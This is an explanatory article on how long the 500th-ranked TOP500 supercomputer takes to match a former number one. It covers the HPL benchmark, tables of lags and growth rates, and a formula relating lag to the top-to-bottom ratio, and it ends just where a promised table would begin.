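# The lag between the top and bottom of the TOP500 supercomputer list

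## What the TOP500 list measures and what the lag means

The TOP500 ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers among those whose owners or makers submit a result. It has come out twice a year since June 1993. It measures speed in floating-point operations per second (Flop/s), where one operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. Speeds on the list range from billions of operations per second (giga, 10^9) in the early years, through tera (10^12) and peta (10^15), to exa (10^18) today.

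A long-standing rule of thumb is that the machine in 500th place reaches the speed of a former number one after about six to eight years. This lag is one measure of how long only a few organizations have the greatest computing power, a question people now ask about the computers that train artificial intelligence (AI). The rule held for the early leaders but later failed. The 500th machine took about 15 years to match the leader of November 2010.

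### How the list began and how a machine gets on it

Starting in 1986, Hans Meuer, a professor at the University of Mannheim in Germany, published yearly counts of the world's supercomputers by manufacturer (TOP500, *Introduction and Objectives*). Counting made sense while "supercomputer" meant a vector machine (one that applies an instruction to a whole row of numbers at once) from one of a few firms. By the end of the 1980s, some of those firms also sold small vector machines, and newcomers sold massively parallel ones, which join hundreds or thousands of processors. A count that gave all of these equal weight revealed little about the market. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) describes two years of experiments with other measures, after which Meuer and his colleague Erich Strohmaier settled on a list with a fixed number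 of places, ranked by measured speed. This removed the need to define a supercomputer, because the speed required to make the list would rise as computers got faster.

The number 500 came from a rough guess at the size of the field. According to a profile of Strohmaier by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, his later employer, the two men knew of several hundred vector supercomputers and were fairly sure there weren't a thousand. They expected to make only one list, but Strohmaier made a second five months later for a conference in Portland, Oregon, mainly to see how much had changed. Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee, who introduced the benchmark behind the ranking, and Horst Simon of Berkeley Lab joined them as editors.

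The June list now appears at the ISC conference in Germany and the November list at the SC conference in the United States. TOP500 (2026) released the 68th edition on November 16, 2026. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China, ranks first with a score of 2.198 Eflop/s.

To enter, a site or manufacturer submits a description of the machine (maker, location, year, processors, memory) and its benchmark result. Submission is voluntary, and some owners of large machines do not submit. The editors contact a random sample of sites to check the submissions. Under the rules in the call for participation by TOP500 (2026), a machine must be able to solve a range of scientific problems and must stay available for an extended period, and the editors disqualify any system whose main purpose is a high ranking. They also limit machines on a manufacturer's own premises to 5 percent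 of that manufacturer's total performance. Without this cap, a manufacturer could fill places near the bottom of the list with machines on its own premises and raise the 500th score without any customer having gained a computer.

### What the benchmark times

The score comes from High Performance Linpack (HPL), which times the solution of a large system of linear equations. It grew out of an appendix to the 1979 user's guide for Linpack, a library of equation-solving routines. The appendix listed running times on 23 computers so that readers could estimate how long their own problems would take. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the benchmark as "in some sense, an accident". Meuer and Strohmaier chose it largely because the results already existed. The main alternative, the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, were closer to real scientific programs, but the available results could rank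 at most 40 percent of the systems.

The problem is to find the vector x in Ax = b, where A is a square table of n rows and n columns and b is a column of n known numbers. The standard program, which Petitet, Whaley and colleagues (2018), in *HPL*, make freely available, works like this:

1. It fills A with random numbers. The matrix is dense, meaning that practically none of its entries are zero.
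2. It subtracts multiples of each row from the rows below, clearing one column after another, until it has split A into two triangular matrices, L and U. Along the way it swaps rows to avoid dividing by very small numbers, which would magnify rounding errors. This is LU factorization with partial pivoting.
3. It uses the triangular matrices to work out the unknowns one at a time.
4. It checks the answer against the original equations and reports the time.

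Nearly all the work is in step 2. Clearing column k means updating about (n − k)² remaining entries, with one multiplication and one subtraction for each. Summed over all n columns, that comes to about 2n³/3 operations. Step 3 adds only a multiple of n², which is negligible when n is large. The speed is then

speed = (2n³/3) ÷ (time in seconds).

The first machine to top the list was the CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, built by Thinking Machines Corporation. TOP500's *CM-5/1024* gives n = 52,224, so A had about 2.7 billion entries and the formula gives 9.5 × 10^13 operations. At its score of 59.7 Gflop/s, the run must have lasted about 26 and a half minutes.

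The operation count in this calculation comes from the formula, not from a tally of what the processors do. A program that used a method with fewer steps, such as Strassen's for multiplying matrices, would therefore finish sooner and be credited with operations it had skipped. The rules forbid such methods, so the list reflects progress in machines and in how well people tune them, but not progress in algorithms.

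Rmax is the highest speed a machine achieves over all the problem sizes its operators try. Larger problems give better scores because the arithmetic grows with n³ and the data only with n², so the processors spend less time waiting for data. The CM-5 reached half its Rmax at n = 24,064. Rpeak is a theoretical maximum, calculated by multiplying the number of operations each processor can complete per clock cycle by its cycles per second, then adding up the results for all the processors. The CM-5 had an Rpeak of 131 Gflop/s and achieved 46 percent of it. LineShine achieves about 80 percent of its 2.736 Eflop/s Rpeak, based on figures in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). All lag comparisons below use Rmax.

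HPL also requires FP64 arithmetic, in which each number takes up 64 bits and carries about 16 decimal digits. AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, and current chips are much faster at that. Dongarra's *Growing Up at Argonne National Laboratory* lists Nvidia's Rubin chip at 33 Tflop/s in FP64 and 4,000 Tflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The TOP500 rules exclude doing most of the work in low precision and then refining the answer to 64-bit accuracy, but a sister benchmark, HPL-MxP, allows it. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, scores 16.7 Eflop/s on HPL-MxP, 9.6 times the HPL result that Dongarra lists beside it. LineShine scores only 3.6 times its HPL result and drops to fourth. Rmax is therefore a poor guide to how fast a machine would be at AI work, and even the order of the leading machines depends on the precision used.

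### Why HPL does not stand for real applications

Strohmaier and colleagues wrote in 2015 that Linpack "was never meant to be an application proxy". The editors wanted a reproducible number and a reasonable upper bound on the speed scientific programs could reach. To test that bound, they compared the Linpack speed of each year's top machine from 1993 to 2014 with the speed of the program that won the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for outstanding scientific computing. The prize-winning programs ran on average at half the top machine's Linpack speed, and the two series grew at almost the same rate, by factors of 1.85 and 1.89 a year. This is decent evidence that Linpack tracked the trend in useful speed at the top of the list. It doesn't show whether the same was true at the bottom, because the prize winners nearly always ran on machines at or near first place.

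Dongarra has since become more critical of his own benchmark. His 2026 slides describe Linpack performance as no longer strongly correlated with the performance of real applications. Most simulations of physical systems use sparse matrices, where almost every entry is zero and the bottleneck is moving data. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) reports that LineShine reaches 22.00 Pflop/s on HPCG, a sparse-matrix benchmark, or 1 percent of its HPL speed. Japan's Fugaku, ninth on the June 2026 list, is third on HPCG with 16.00 Pflop/s. So when a machine in 500th place equals an old leader's Rmax, it has matched that leader at dense linear algebra in FP64, but it might be slower or faster at simulating the weather.

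### The lag, worked for the CM-5

The entry level of a list is the Rmax of its 500th system. The lag is the number of years from the list on which a score first ranks number one to the first list whose entry level is at least that high.

The CM-5 scored 59.7 Gflop/s in June 1993, when the entry level was about 0.42 Gflop/s, so the 500th place had to become about 142 times faster to catch up. *17th Edition of TOP500 List of World's Fastest Supercomputers Released* (Strohmaier, Meuer and Dongarra, 2001) gives the entry level as 43.82 Gflop/s in June 2000, 55.1 in November 2000 and 67.8 in June 2001. The June 2001 list was the first with an entry level above the CM-5's score, so the lag is eight years, at the upper edge of the rule of thumb.

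TOP500 publishes only two lists a year, so a lag is accurate only to about half a year. The early data are slightly less certain because, as TOP500 notes, the editors in a few cases interpolated a score between two measured machine sizes or scaled it by clock speed. An error of 8 or 9 percent in the November 2000 entry level would have been enough to reduce the CM-5's lag to seven and a half years.

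The lag is defined for each top score rather than for each machine. ASCI White, an IBM system at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, led the list in November 2000 with 4.9 Tflop/s and again in June 2001 with an improved score of 7.2 Tflop/s, and each of those scores has its own lag.

The lag is the time it takes for a speed to spread from one listed system to 500. In June 1993 only one machine on the list, the CM-5, could do 59.7 Gflop/s, and the runners-up reached 30.4 (TOP500 1993). When the entry level passed 59.7, at least 500 machines could do it, but their owners were still a small and wealthy group. Such speeds take longer to reach everyone else, but eventually do. Dongarra's slides put his laptop at 426 Gflop/s, seven times the speed of the CM-5.

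### How long a machine lasts is a different matter

The CM-5 left the TOP500 two and a half years before its eight-year lag was over, without ever falling to last place. TOP500's rankings for the Los Alamos machine, which was later listed with 32 more processors and the same score, put it 10th in December 1995 and 43rd in June 1997. TOP500's *CM-5/1056* shows its last appearance, at 80th place in November 1998. Faster newcomers cannot have pushed it off the list after that, because a year and a half later the entry level was still only 43.82 Gflop/s, below the CM-5's score. The list covers only machines in existence at the time.

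Some machines also stay on the list longer than expected. Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel led the November 1993 list with about 124 Gflop/s. Eight years later it ranked 130th, because its owners had upgraded it to 229 Gflop/s. TOP500 (2001) reported an entry level of 94.3 Gflop/s, still below the machine's original score. Retirement and upgrades depend on running costs, budgets and what a laboratory needs next, but neither affects the lag once a score is recorded. Most systems on the list are much newer. Over roughly its first two decades, their average age was 1.26 years.

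### Absolute catch-up and relative gap

The lag compares today's 500th machine with the leader of some earlier year. The top-to-bottom ratio compares first and 500th place on the same list by dividing the number one's Rmax by the entry level. The lag measures absolute catch-up and the ratio measures the relative gap, so they can move in opposite directions.

| List | Number one | Its Rmax | Entry level | Top-to-bottom ratio |
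|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | CM-5 | 59.7 Gflop/s | 0.42 Gflop/s | 142 |
| June 2001 | ASCI White | 7,226 Gflop/s | 67.8 Gflop/s | 107 |
| 2015 | Tianhe-2 | 33.9 Pflop/s | 0.165 Pflop/s | 205 |
| June 2026 | LineShine | 2,198 Pflop/s | 2.66 Pflop/s | 826 |

In June 2001 the 500th system had caught up with the CM-5, but ASCI White was 107 times faster than the 500th system. The bottom of the list had grown very fast for eight years, but the top had grown nearly as fast, so the relative gap had narrowed only slightly.

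The two measures diverge in the later rows. Tianhe-1A, the Chinese machine that led the list in November 2010, scored 2.57 Pflop/s, according to TOP500's history of the number ones. By June 2026 the entry level was 2.66 Pflop/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), so it had caught up with Tianhe-1A in absolute terms. But between 2015 and June 2026 the entry level rose 16-fold while the top score rose 65-fold, so the relative gap quadrupled.

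Which of the two matters depends on what the computer is for. If a job needs a fixed amount of arithmetic, such as a simulation at a given level of detail, a laboratory with the 500th machine can do in 2026 roughly what only the leader could do in 2010, and LineShine's speed makes no difference to that laboratory. If the advantage comes from having more computing power than a rival, the old leader's score is irrelevant, and the owner of the 500th machine was worse placed in June 2026 than in 2015.

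## How long each former number one took to be matched

### Where the rule comes from

The six-to-eight-year rule dates from 2012 or earlier. Meuer and Gietl stated it that year in their paper *Supercomputers*, and added that a system takes another eight to ten years to go from 500th place to the level of a notebook computer.

They used the 39 lists from June 1993 to June 2012. They plotted the scores of first and 500th place on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and fitted a line to each series by least squares. Both scores doubled about every 13 months, so the two lines were almost parallel. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which was therefore nearly the same at every height. A single figure could give the lag for every leading system, including recent ones that the 500th machine was still far from matching.

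By June 2012, the 500th-ranked machine had matched eight former leaders, the most recent being Japan's Earth Simulator, which took first place in 2002. It had not yet matched any later leader, so for those machines the rule was still a forecast.

Other editors of the list may have used the rule before 2012. *Future Trends in Computing* (Simon, 2010), a lecture at Berkeley, showed the same curves for the first 34 lists and projected them forward, but the text of the slides doesn't give the gap in years. *Exponential Technologies* (Simon, 2025) extended the curves to El Capitan, also without a figure for the gap.

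### The completed lags

One can test the rule by calculating how long the entry level took to reach each machine's first winning score. The Numerical Wind Tunnel, for example, took first place in November 1993 with 124.2 Gflop/s. According to TOP500's announcements, the entry level rose from 94.3 Gflop/s in November 2001 to 134.3 Gflop/s in June 2002, so the lag was eight and a half years.

The table below shows how long the list's entry level took to match each machine that first took the lead between 1993 and 2011. Most of the winning scores come from TOP500's history of the number ones, and TOP500 publishes the entry level with each new list.

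| Number one | First winning score | List | Entry level that matched it | List | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5 | 59.7 Gflop/s | June 1993 | 67.8 Gflop/s | June 2001 | 8 |
| Numerical Wind Tunnel | 124.2 Gflop/s | Nov 1993 | 134.3 Gflop/s | June 2002 | 8.5 |
| Intel Paragon | 143.4 Gflop/s | June 1994 | 195.8 Gflop/s | Nov 2002 | 8.5 |
| Hitachi SR2201 | 232.4 Gflop/s | June 1996 | 245.1 Gflop/s | June 2003 | 7 |
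| CP-PACS | 368.2 Gflop/s | Nov 1996 | 403.4 Gflop/s | Nov 2003 | 7 |
| ASCI Red | 1.068 Tflop/s | June 1997 | 1.17 Tflop/s | June 2005 | 8 |
| ASCI White | 4.9 Tflop/s | Nov 2000 | 5.9 Tflop/s | Nov 2007 | 7 |
| Earth Simulator | 35.86 Tflop/s | June 2002 | 40.1 Tflop/s | June 2011 | 9 |
| BlueGene/L | 70.72 Tflop/s | Nov 2004 | 76.5 Tflop/s | Nov 2012 | 8 |
| Roadrunner | 1.026 Pflop/s | June 2008 | 1.14 Pflop/s | Nov 2019 | 11.5 |
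| Jaguar | 1.759 Pflop/s | Nov 2009 | 1.87 Pflop/s | June 2023 | 13.5 |
| Tianhe-1A | 2.566 Pflop/s | Nov 2010 | 2.57 Pflop/s | Nov 2025 | 15 |
| K computer | 8.16 Pflop/s | June 2011 | none by Nov 2026 | – | over 15.5 |

The first nine machines fit the rule fairly well. Their lags run from seven to nine years and average just under eight. None is as short as six, and three are slightly over eight, so "seven to nine years" would have been a better description.

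The difference probably arises because Meuer and Gietl fitted a line through all the lists, whereas the table counts from the first list each machine led. They point out that the top score moves in steps, because a new leader usually stays in first place for several lists. The fitted line runs through the middle of these steps. The Earth Simulator led with the same score from June 2002 to June 2004, so its lag is nine years counted from the first of those lists but only seven from the last.

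After BlueGene/L the lag grew quickly, to 11.5 years for Roadrunner, 13.5 for Jaguar and 15 for Tianhe-1A. The rule held to within a year for machines that first took the lead between 1993 and 2004. It has failed for every later leader old enough for the rule to be tested, and none of those has had a lag under eleven years. Anyone who checked the rule against completed lags between 2001 and 2012 would have found it about right. The 500th machine matched BlueGene/L's first score in November 2012, one list after the last that Meuer and Gietl used.

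Two of their forecasts, one for the bottom of the list and one for the top, were each about three years too early. They expected every system on the list to exceed 1 Pflop/s in 2016, eight years after Roadrunner became the first to do so, but this didn't happen until June 2019. They also expected the first Exaflop/s system by 2019, but it appeared on the June 2022 list, when Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached that speed.

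### Longer lags without larger leads

A lag can be long because the leader started far ahead or because the bottom of the list was slow to catch up. The Earth Simulator's nine-year lag is not surprising given how far ahead it started. It was almost five times as fast as ASCI White, the previous leader, a jump that TOP500 describes as without parallel in the list's history. On its first list, it was 267 times as fast as the 500th system, compared with 142 times for the CM-5.

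The later machines did not start as far ahead. When BlueGene/L took first place in November 2004, the entry level was about 0.85 Tflop/s, so the leader was 83 times as fast as the 500th system. When Tianhe-1A took first place six years later, the entry level was 31.1 Tflop/s and the ratio was again about 83. Jaguar's ratio in November 2009 was similar, at 88, based on the entry level of 20.05 Tflop/s that Simon shows. The entry level took eight years to reach BlueGene/L's 2004 speed and 15 years to reach Tianhe-1A's 2010 speed. The lag grew because the entry level was rising more slowly.

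The score needed to get onto the list now rises more slowly than it did in the early 2000s. It rose ninefold in the three and a half years from June 2000 to November 2003, from 43.82 to 403.4 Gflop/s. The most recent tenfold rise, from 0.286 Pflop/s in June 2016 to 2.857 Pflop/s in November 2026, took ten and a half years.

### Close calls

Some of the longest lags would have been shorter if the machine in 500th place had been slightly faster. In June 2019 the entry level was 1.022 Pflop/s, less than half a percent below Roadrunner's first winning score of 1.026. A match then would have cut the lag from 11.5 years to 11. In November 2022 the entry level was 1.73 Pflop/s, less than 2 percent too low to match Jaguar.

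Rounding leaves it unclear whether Tianhe-1A took 15 or 15.5 years to be matched. It scored 2.566 Pflop/s, and TOP500 gives the November 2025 entry level as 2.57 Pflop/s, which could stand for anything from 2.565 to 2.575. If the true entry level was below 2.566, the match came on the next list, in June 2026, and the lag is 15.5 years. The lag cannot be shorter than 15 years, because the entry level in June 2025 was only 2.44 Pflop/s, according to TOP500.

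In each case the error is at most half a year, which is small next to the increase from about eight years to 15.

### The claim about notebooks

The second half of the rule, that performance takes eight to ten years to go from 500th place to notebook level, is harder to test because nobody keeps a comparable list of notebooks. Meuer and Gietl used Linpack scores that Andreas Stiller, of the German publisher Heise, had collected over ten years. A powerful notebook reached 70 Gflop/s at the beginning of 2012, six times as fast as one four years earlier.

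That put notebooks ahead of the CM-5. The 500th system had passed the CM-5's score in June 2001, so notebooks took up to 10.5 years longer, roughly in line with the rule. In total, notebooks took up to 18.5 years to pass the CM-5 after it ranked first, compared with a predicted 14 to 18 years.

The prediction looks worse for ASCI Red, the first machine to reach 1 Tflop/s. The entry level passed its score in June 2005, so the rule implies a notebook of the same speed between 2013 and 2015, and Meuer and Gietl predicted 2015. But the laptop in Dongarra's 2026 slides reaches 426 Gflop/s, less than half of ASCI Red's first score. It is about six times as fast as the 2012 notebook, so an improvement that once took four years took up to 14. This is only one laptop, and perhaps not a very powerful one, so a faster model may well have passed 1 Tflop/s earlier. Still, it suggests that notebooks, like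 the bottom of the TOP500, have improved much more slowly since 2012.

### How upgrades change the result

Owners often enlarge or retune a machine while it is in first place, and the higher score may take more or less time to be matched than the original score.

| Machine | Raised score | List | Entry level that matched it | List | Lag (years) | Lag of first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
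| ASCI White | 7.226 Tflop/s | June 2001 | 9.0 Tflop/s | June 2008 | 7 | 7 |
| BlueGene/L | 136.8 Tflop/s | June 2005 | 153 Tflop/s | Nov 2014 | 9.5 | 8 |
| BlueGene/L | 280.6 Tflop/s | Nov 2005 | 286 Tflop/s | June 2016 | 10.5 | 8 |
| BlueGene/L | 478.2 Tflop/s | Nov 2007 | 549 Tflop/s | Nov 2017 | 10 | 8 |
| Roadrunner | 1.105 Pflop/s | Nov 2008 | 1.14 Pflop/s | Nov 2019 | 11 | 11.5 |
| K computer | 10.51 Pflop/s | Nov 2011 | none by Nov 2026 | – | over 15 | over 15.5 |

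When a leader's score increases, its lag grows if the 500th system takes longer to cover the increase than the leader did, and shrinks if it takes less time. ASCI White's score rose by almost half in six months. The 500th system later took six months to cover that increase, so the lag stayed at seven years. BlueGene/L became almost seven times faster in three years, but the 500th system needed five years to cover the same increase, and the lag grew from eight years to ten. Roadrunner's lag shrank because the 500th system passed both of its scores on the same list, in November 2019.

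The BlueGene/L upgrades also fill a gap in the main table, which has no new leader between November 2004 and June 2008, and they show more precisely when the rule stopped holding. The score that first led the list in November 2004 still had a lag of eight years, but the score that led in June 2005 had a lag of nine and a half years.

Mixing the dates of one score with those of another gives a misleading lag. Counting from BlueGene/L's first appearance at number one, in 2004, to the match of its final score gives 13 years, but no machine in the world had reached that final score, 478.2 Tflop/s on Linpack, in 2004. The choice of score alone can make the lag for this machine eight, ten or thirteen years, so any quoted lag should come with the score and date it refers to.

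Improvements made after a machine loses first place do not count. ASCI White rose to 7.304 Tflop/s on the TOP500 list of June 2003, when it was in fourth place. Jaguar reached 1.94 Pflop/s by June 2012, when it ranked sixth.

More recent leaders have improved in the same way. *Fastest supercomputer by year* shows Summit, also at Oak Ridge, at 143.5 Pflop/s in 2018 and 148.6 in 2019, up from 122.3 when it first took the lead. Frontier rose from 1.102 Eflop/s in 2022 to 1.194 in 2023, and to 1.353 after El Capitan had overtaken it. El Capitan rose from 1.742 to 1.809 Eflop/s while in first place.

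### Leaders since 2011

The 500th system has not yet matched any machine that first ranked number one in 2011 or later. The entry level in November 2026 was 2.857 Pflop/s, according to *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews.

| Number one | First winning score | List | Years elapsed by Nov 2026 | Score relative to Nov 2026 entry level |
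|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer | 8.16 Pflop/s | June 2011 | 15.5 | 2.9 times |
| Sequoia | 16.32 Pflop/s | June 2012 | 14.5 | 5.7 times |
| Titan | 17.6 Pflop/s | Nov 2012 | 14 | 6.2 times |
| Tianhe-2 | 33.86 Pflop/s | June 2013 | 13.5 | 12 times |
| Sunway TaihuLight | 93.01 Pflop/s | June 2016 | 10.5 | 33 times |
| Summit | 122.3 Pflop/s | June 2018 | 8.5 | 43 times |
| Fugaku | 415.5 Pflop/s | June 2020 | 6.5 | 145 times |
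| Frontier | 1,102 Pflop/s | June 2022 | 4.5 | 386 times |
| El Capitan | 1,742 Pflop/s | Nov 2024 | 2 | 610 times |
| LineShine | 2,198 Pflop/s | June 2026 | 0.5 | 769 times |

The elapsed times are lower bounds on the lags. The K computer, for example, has gone unmatched for 15 and a half years. The next list is due in June 2027, so the K computer's lag will be at least 16 years, and longer unless the entry level almost triples by then.

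Statisticians call such unfinished observations censored, and leaving them out biases the result. The twelve completed lags average nine and a quarter years, but this average includes a recent leader only if the 500th system caught up with it quickly. It therefore leaves out recent leaders with long lags. A study of lifespans would have the same problem if it counted only people who had already died.

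The lower bounds are enough to reject the rule for six of these ten machines, from the K computer to Summit, because each has gone more than eight years without being matched. Fugaku has a year and a half left, but for the rule to hold, the entry level would have to rise 145-fold in that time, and it has risen only 47-fold since June 2012. Frontier, El Capitan and LineShine are too recent for a direct test of the rule.

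### How far newer speeds have spread

For recent leaders, whose lags are incomplete, one can instead count how many machines have reached a given speed so far.

By November 2026, the 100th system scored 22.74 Pflop/s and the 50th scored 55.81, according to ServerNews. At least 100 listed machines were therefore faster than Sequoia and Titan, which led the list in 2012, and at least 50 were faster than Tianhe-2, which led it in 2013. At least 100 systems had already passed Titan a year earlier, when the 100th scored 18.08 Pflop/s.

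Counting machines above a round number allows a comparison with earlier decades.

| Speed | First number one to reach it | Listed systems at that speed later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Tflop/s | ASCI Red, June 1997 | 47 after 5.5 years, 131 after 6.5, all 500 after 8 |
| 1 Pflop/s | Roadrunner, June 2008 | 20 after 4 years, all 500 after 11 |
| 100 Pflop/s | Summit, June 2018 | 27 after 8.5 years |
| 1 Eflop/s | Frontier, June 2022 | 5 after 4.5 years |

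The counts for 1 Tflop/s come from the TOP500 announcements of November 2002 and November 2003. The number of machines that had reached that speed almost tripled in the year between them. Every machine on the list had reached 1 Tflop/s eight years after ASCI Red did, but only 27 had reached 100 Pflop/s eight and a half years after Summit did. The slowdown therefore extends beyond the last few places on the list.

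Submission is voluntary, so the true number of systems above 100 Pflop/s or 1 Eflop/s may be higher. If owners submitted their unlisted machines, those fast enough to qualify would push slower systems off the list and raise the 500th score, and some of the lags since 2008 might turn out shorter.

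## The formula behind the lag

How long a former number one goes unmatched depends on how far ahead it starts and how fast the entry level rises afterwards. The lead is the top-to-bottom ratio, R, on the first list with that top score. The entry-level growth is g, the factor by which the 500th score rises in a year. If the entry level on the first list is E, the leader's score is R × E. After t years of steady growth the entry level is E × g^t, and the 500th system has caught up when

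E × g^t = R × E.

E cancels, leaving g^t = R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

lag = ln(R) ÷ ln(g).

Counting doublings gives the same result. The CM-5 started 141 times as fast as the 500th system, so the entry level had to double slightly more than seven times to catch up. Growing by a factor of 1.91 a year, it doubles every 13 months, which makes the lag just under eight years. If the CM-5 had been twice as fast, the lag would have been only 13 months longer.

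The formula assumes that the entry level grows steadily after the starting date. Later leaders do not affect the result. El Capitan's arrival, for example, did not change how much the entry level must grow to match Frontier. Growth before the starting date is useful only for estimating later growth. If growth is uneven, the 500th system still catches up once its total growth equals R, but a rate measured in advance may give the wrong date.

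The rule of thumb is the special case in which first and 500th place grow at the same rate, as in Meuer and Gietl's fit. R and the lag then stay about the same from one leader to the next.

### Three growth rates

In 2015, Strohmaier and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the list's history. They found that performance grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008, after which the 500th system's performance grew by a factor of 1.55 a year. They put this at roughly a 1,000-fold rise every 11 years at the old rate and a 100-fold rise at the new one.

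Growth at the bottom stayed close to 1.55 for about four more years. The entry level rose by a factor of 1.58 a year from June 2015, when it was 165 Tflop/s, to June 2019, when it was 1,022 according to VentureBeat's *Top500 China has 219 of the world's fastest supercomputers*. Over the next two years the rate fell to 1.22. Dongarra (2021), in *HPC*, gives the June 2021 entry level as 1.52 Pflop/s, and ServerNews gives 2.857 for November 2026, five years and five months later. The growth rate over that period is

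g = (2.857 ÷ 1.52)^(1/5.42) ≈ 1.124,

or about 1.12. At this rate the entry level takes 59 years to rise 1,000-fold. TOP500 puts the June 2021 figure at 1.51 rather than 1.52, which makes almost no difference.

The list as a whole slowed earlier and less sharply. Strohmaier (2018), in *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List*, dates the slowdowns to June 2008 and June 2013. The time needed for a 1,000-fold increase rose from 11 years to 15 and then to 20, which corresponds to growth by a factor of 1.41 a year. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, also dates the drop in the growth of total performance to about 2013. The formula needs the growth of the 500th system alone, so growth figures for the whole list should not be used in it.

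The older rates come from curves fitted through many lists, while 1.12 comes from only two. This difference has little effect on the comparison, because calculating the older rates from two lists gives 1.94 for June 1993 to June 2008 and 1.52 for June 2008 to June 2015.

### Testing the formula on machines already matched

For the CM-5, ln(141) is 4.95 and ln(1.91) is 0.647, so the formula gives 7.7 years. The table compares the formula's results at the two older growth rates with the actual lags.

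| Number one | Top-to-bottom ratio on its first list | Lag at growth of 1.91 (years) | Lag at growth of 1.55 (years) | Observed lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5, June 1993 | 141 | 7.7 | 11.3 | 8 |
| ASCI White, Nov 2000 | 90 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 7 |
| Earth Simulator, June 2002 | 267 | 8.6 | 12.7 | 9 |
| BlueGene/L, Nov 2004 | 83 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 8 |
| Roadrunner, June 2008 | 114 | 7.3 | 10.8 | 11.5 |
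| Jaguar, Nov 2009 | 88 | 6.9 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Tianhe-1A, Nov 2010 | 83 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 15 |

For the first three machines, annual growth by a factor of 1.91 predicts the lag to within half a year. The predictions fall slightly short because the list comes out only twice a year. The CM-5's predicted 7.7 years, for example, end in early 2001, but the next list came out in June.

This is weaker evidence than it looks because Strohmaier and colleagues calculated the 1.91 from the same years. The Earth Simulator result was also partly luck. The entry level grew by a factor of 2.02 a year from June 2002 to June 2008 and 1.65 a year over the next three years, and these deviations from 1.91 nearly cancelled out.

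A forecast is a better test of the assumption of steady growth. In 1997 Meuer extended the fitted lines and announced that every system on the list would exceed 1 Tflop/s by 2005, as he recalled in a retrospective quoted in HPCwire's *A Decade and a Half of the TOP500* (2008). The entry level reached 1.17 Tflop/s in June 2005. The assumption therefore held well for at least eight years, though Meuer had only about four years of data when he made the forecast.

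That assumption was bad for Roadrunner, which scored 1,026 Tflop/s on the June 2008 list, when the entry level was 9.0 Tflop/s (TOP500, 2008). If the entry level grew by a factor of 1.91 a year, the formula predicts that the 500th system would catch up in late 2015. With a factor of 1.55, it predicts spring 2019, about half a year before the actual match. The formula therefore works well for Roadrunner with the right growth rate, but nobody could have known that rate in 2008.

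For Jaguar and Tianhe-1A, even an annual growth factor of 1.55 is much too high. The entry level had to rise 83-fold to match Tianhe-1A. It rose 49-fold in the first ten and a half years, up to June 2021, but the remaining 1.7-fold increase took another four and a half years. At a growth factor of 1.55, that increase would have taken 14 months.

### What the formula gives for the K computer, Frontier, El Capitan and LineShine

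For a machine that has not yet been matched, the calculation can start from the latest list, with R as the machine's first winning score divided by the current entry level. For LineShine, R is 2,198 ÷ 2.857, or 769, in November 2026, down from 826 in June.

| Number one | Score relative to Nov 2026 entry level | Further years at growth of 1.12 | At growth of 1.55 | At growth of 1.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
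| K computer | 2.9 | 9 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Frontier | 386 | 51 | 14 | 9 |
| El Capitan | 610 | 55 | 15 | 10 |
| LineShine | 769 | 57 | 15 | 10 |

The 1.12 column uses the unrounded rate. Rounding it to exactly 1.12 would add more than a year and a half to LineShine's figure.

These waits are counted from November 2026, so the full lags are longer, by 15 and a half years for the K computer. Even if growth returned to 1.91 immediately, the K computer's lag would be about 17 years, more than twice the lag given by the rule of thumb. At growth of 1.12, it would be between 24 and 25 years.

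These figures are not forecasts. The 57-year figure for LineShine extends a rate measured over less than five and a half years to a period more than ten times as long. The TOP500 is 33 years old, and growth at the bottom has dropped at least twice in that time. Around the list's 20th anniversary, in TOP500's *No Exascale for You An Interview with Berkeley Lab's Horst Simon*, Simon, one of the list's editors, argued that the methods used to predict when machines would pass the teraflop and petaflop marks no longer applied. He was talking about the top of the list, but his objection applies at least as strongly to the bottom, where growth has since slowed much more.

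LineShine's lead over the 500th system is the same in all three columns, but the wait ranges from 10 to 57 years depending on how fast the bottom of the list grows.

### Slow growth matters more than the wider gap

Compared with 1993, the leader is further ahead and the entry level is rising more slowly. Changing one of these at a time shows how much each contributes to the lag.

| | Growth of 1.91 | Growth of 1.12 |
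|---|---|---|
| 1993 ratio (141) | 7.7 years | 42.5 years |
| November 2026 ratio (769) | 10.3 years | 57 years |

Today's much larger gap would add only two and a half years to the CM-5's lag if the growth rate had stayed the same, while today's slower growth would add almost 35 years if the gap had stayed the same. Slower growth multiplies the lag by about 5.6 regardless of the gap, and the wider gap multiplies it by about 1.3 regardless of the growth rate.

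The gap affects the lag less than the doubling time does because the formula uses the gap's logarithm. The ratio has grown more than fivefold, from 141 to 769, but this adds fewer than two and a half doublings. Meanwhile, the time per doubling has gone from 13 months to almost six years, and this applies to every doubling, including the seven that the entry level already needed in 1993.

The timing supports the same conclusion. Lags lengthened from Roadrunner on, but the ratio was only 171 when Summit took first place in June 2018, using the entry level of 716 Tflop/s given in Strohmaier's slides. Fugaku started at a ratio of 338 two years later, and LineShine started at 826.

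The two causes are not independent, because a slow-growing bottom also widens the gap. The top has slowed as well. From Tianhe-2's first list in June 2013 to LineShine's in June 2026, the leading score grew by a factor of about 1.38 a year, well below the old 1.91. The gap widened because the bottom slowed even more. This strengthens the conclusion, since some of the effect attributed to the wider gap in the table is due to slow growth at the bottom.

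### How much the choice of years matters

The growth rate of 1.12 depends on measuring from June 2021. The table shows LineShine's projected wait for other starting lists, all measured to November 2026.

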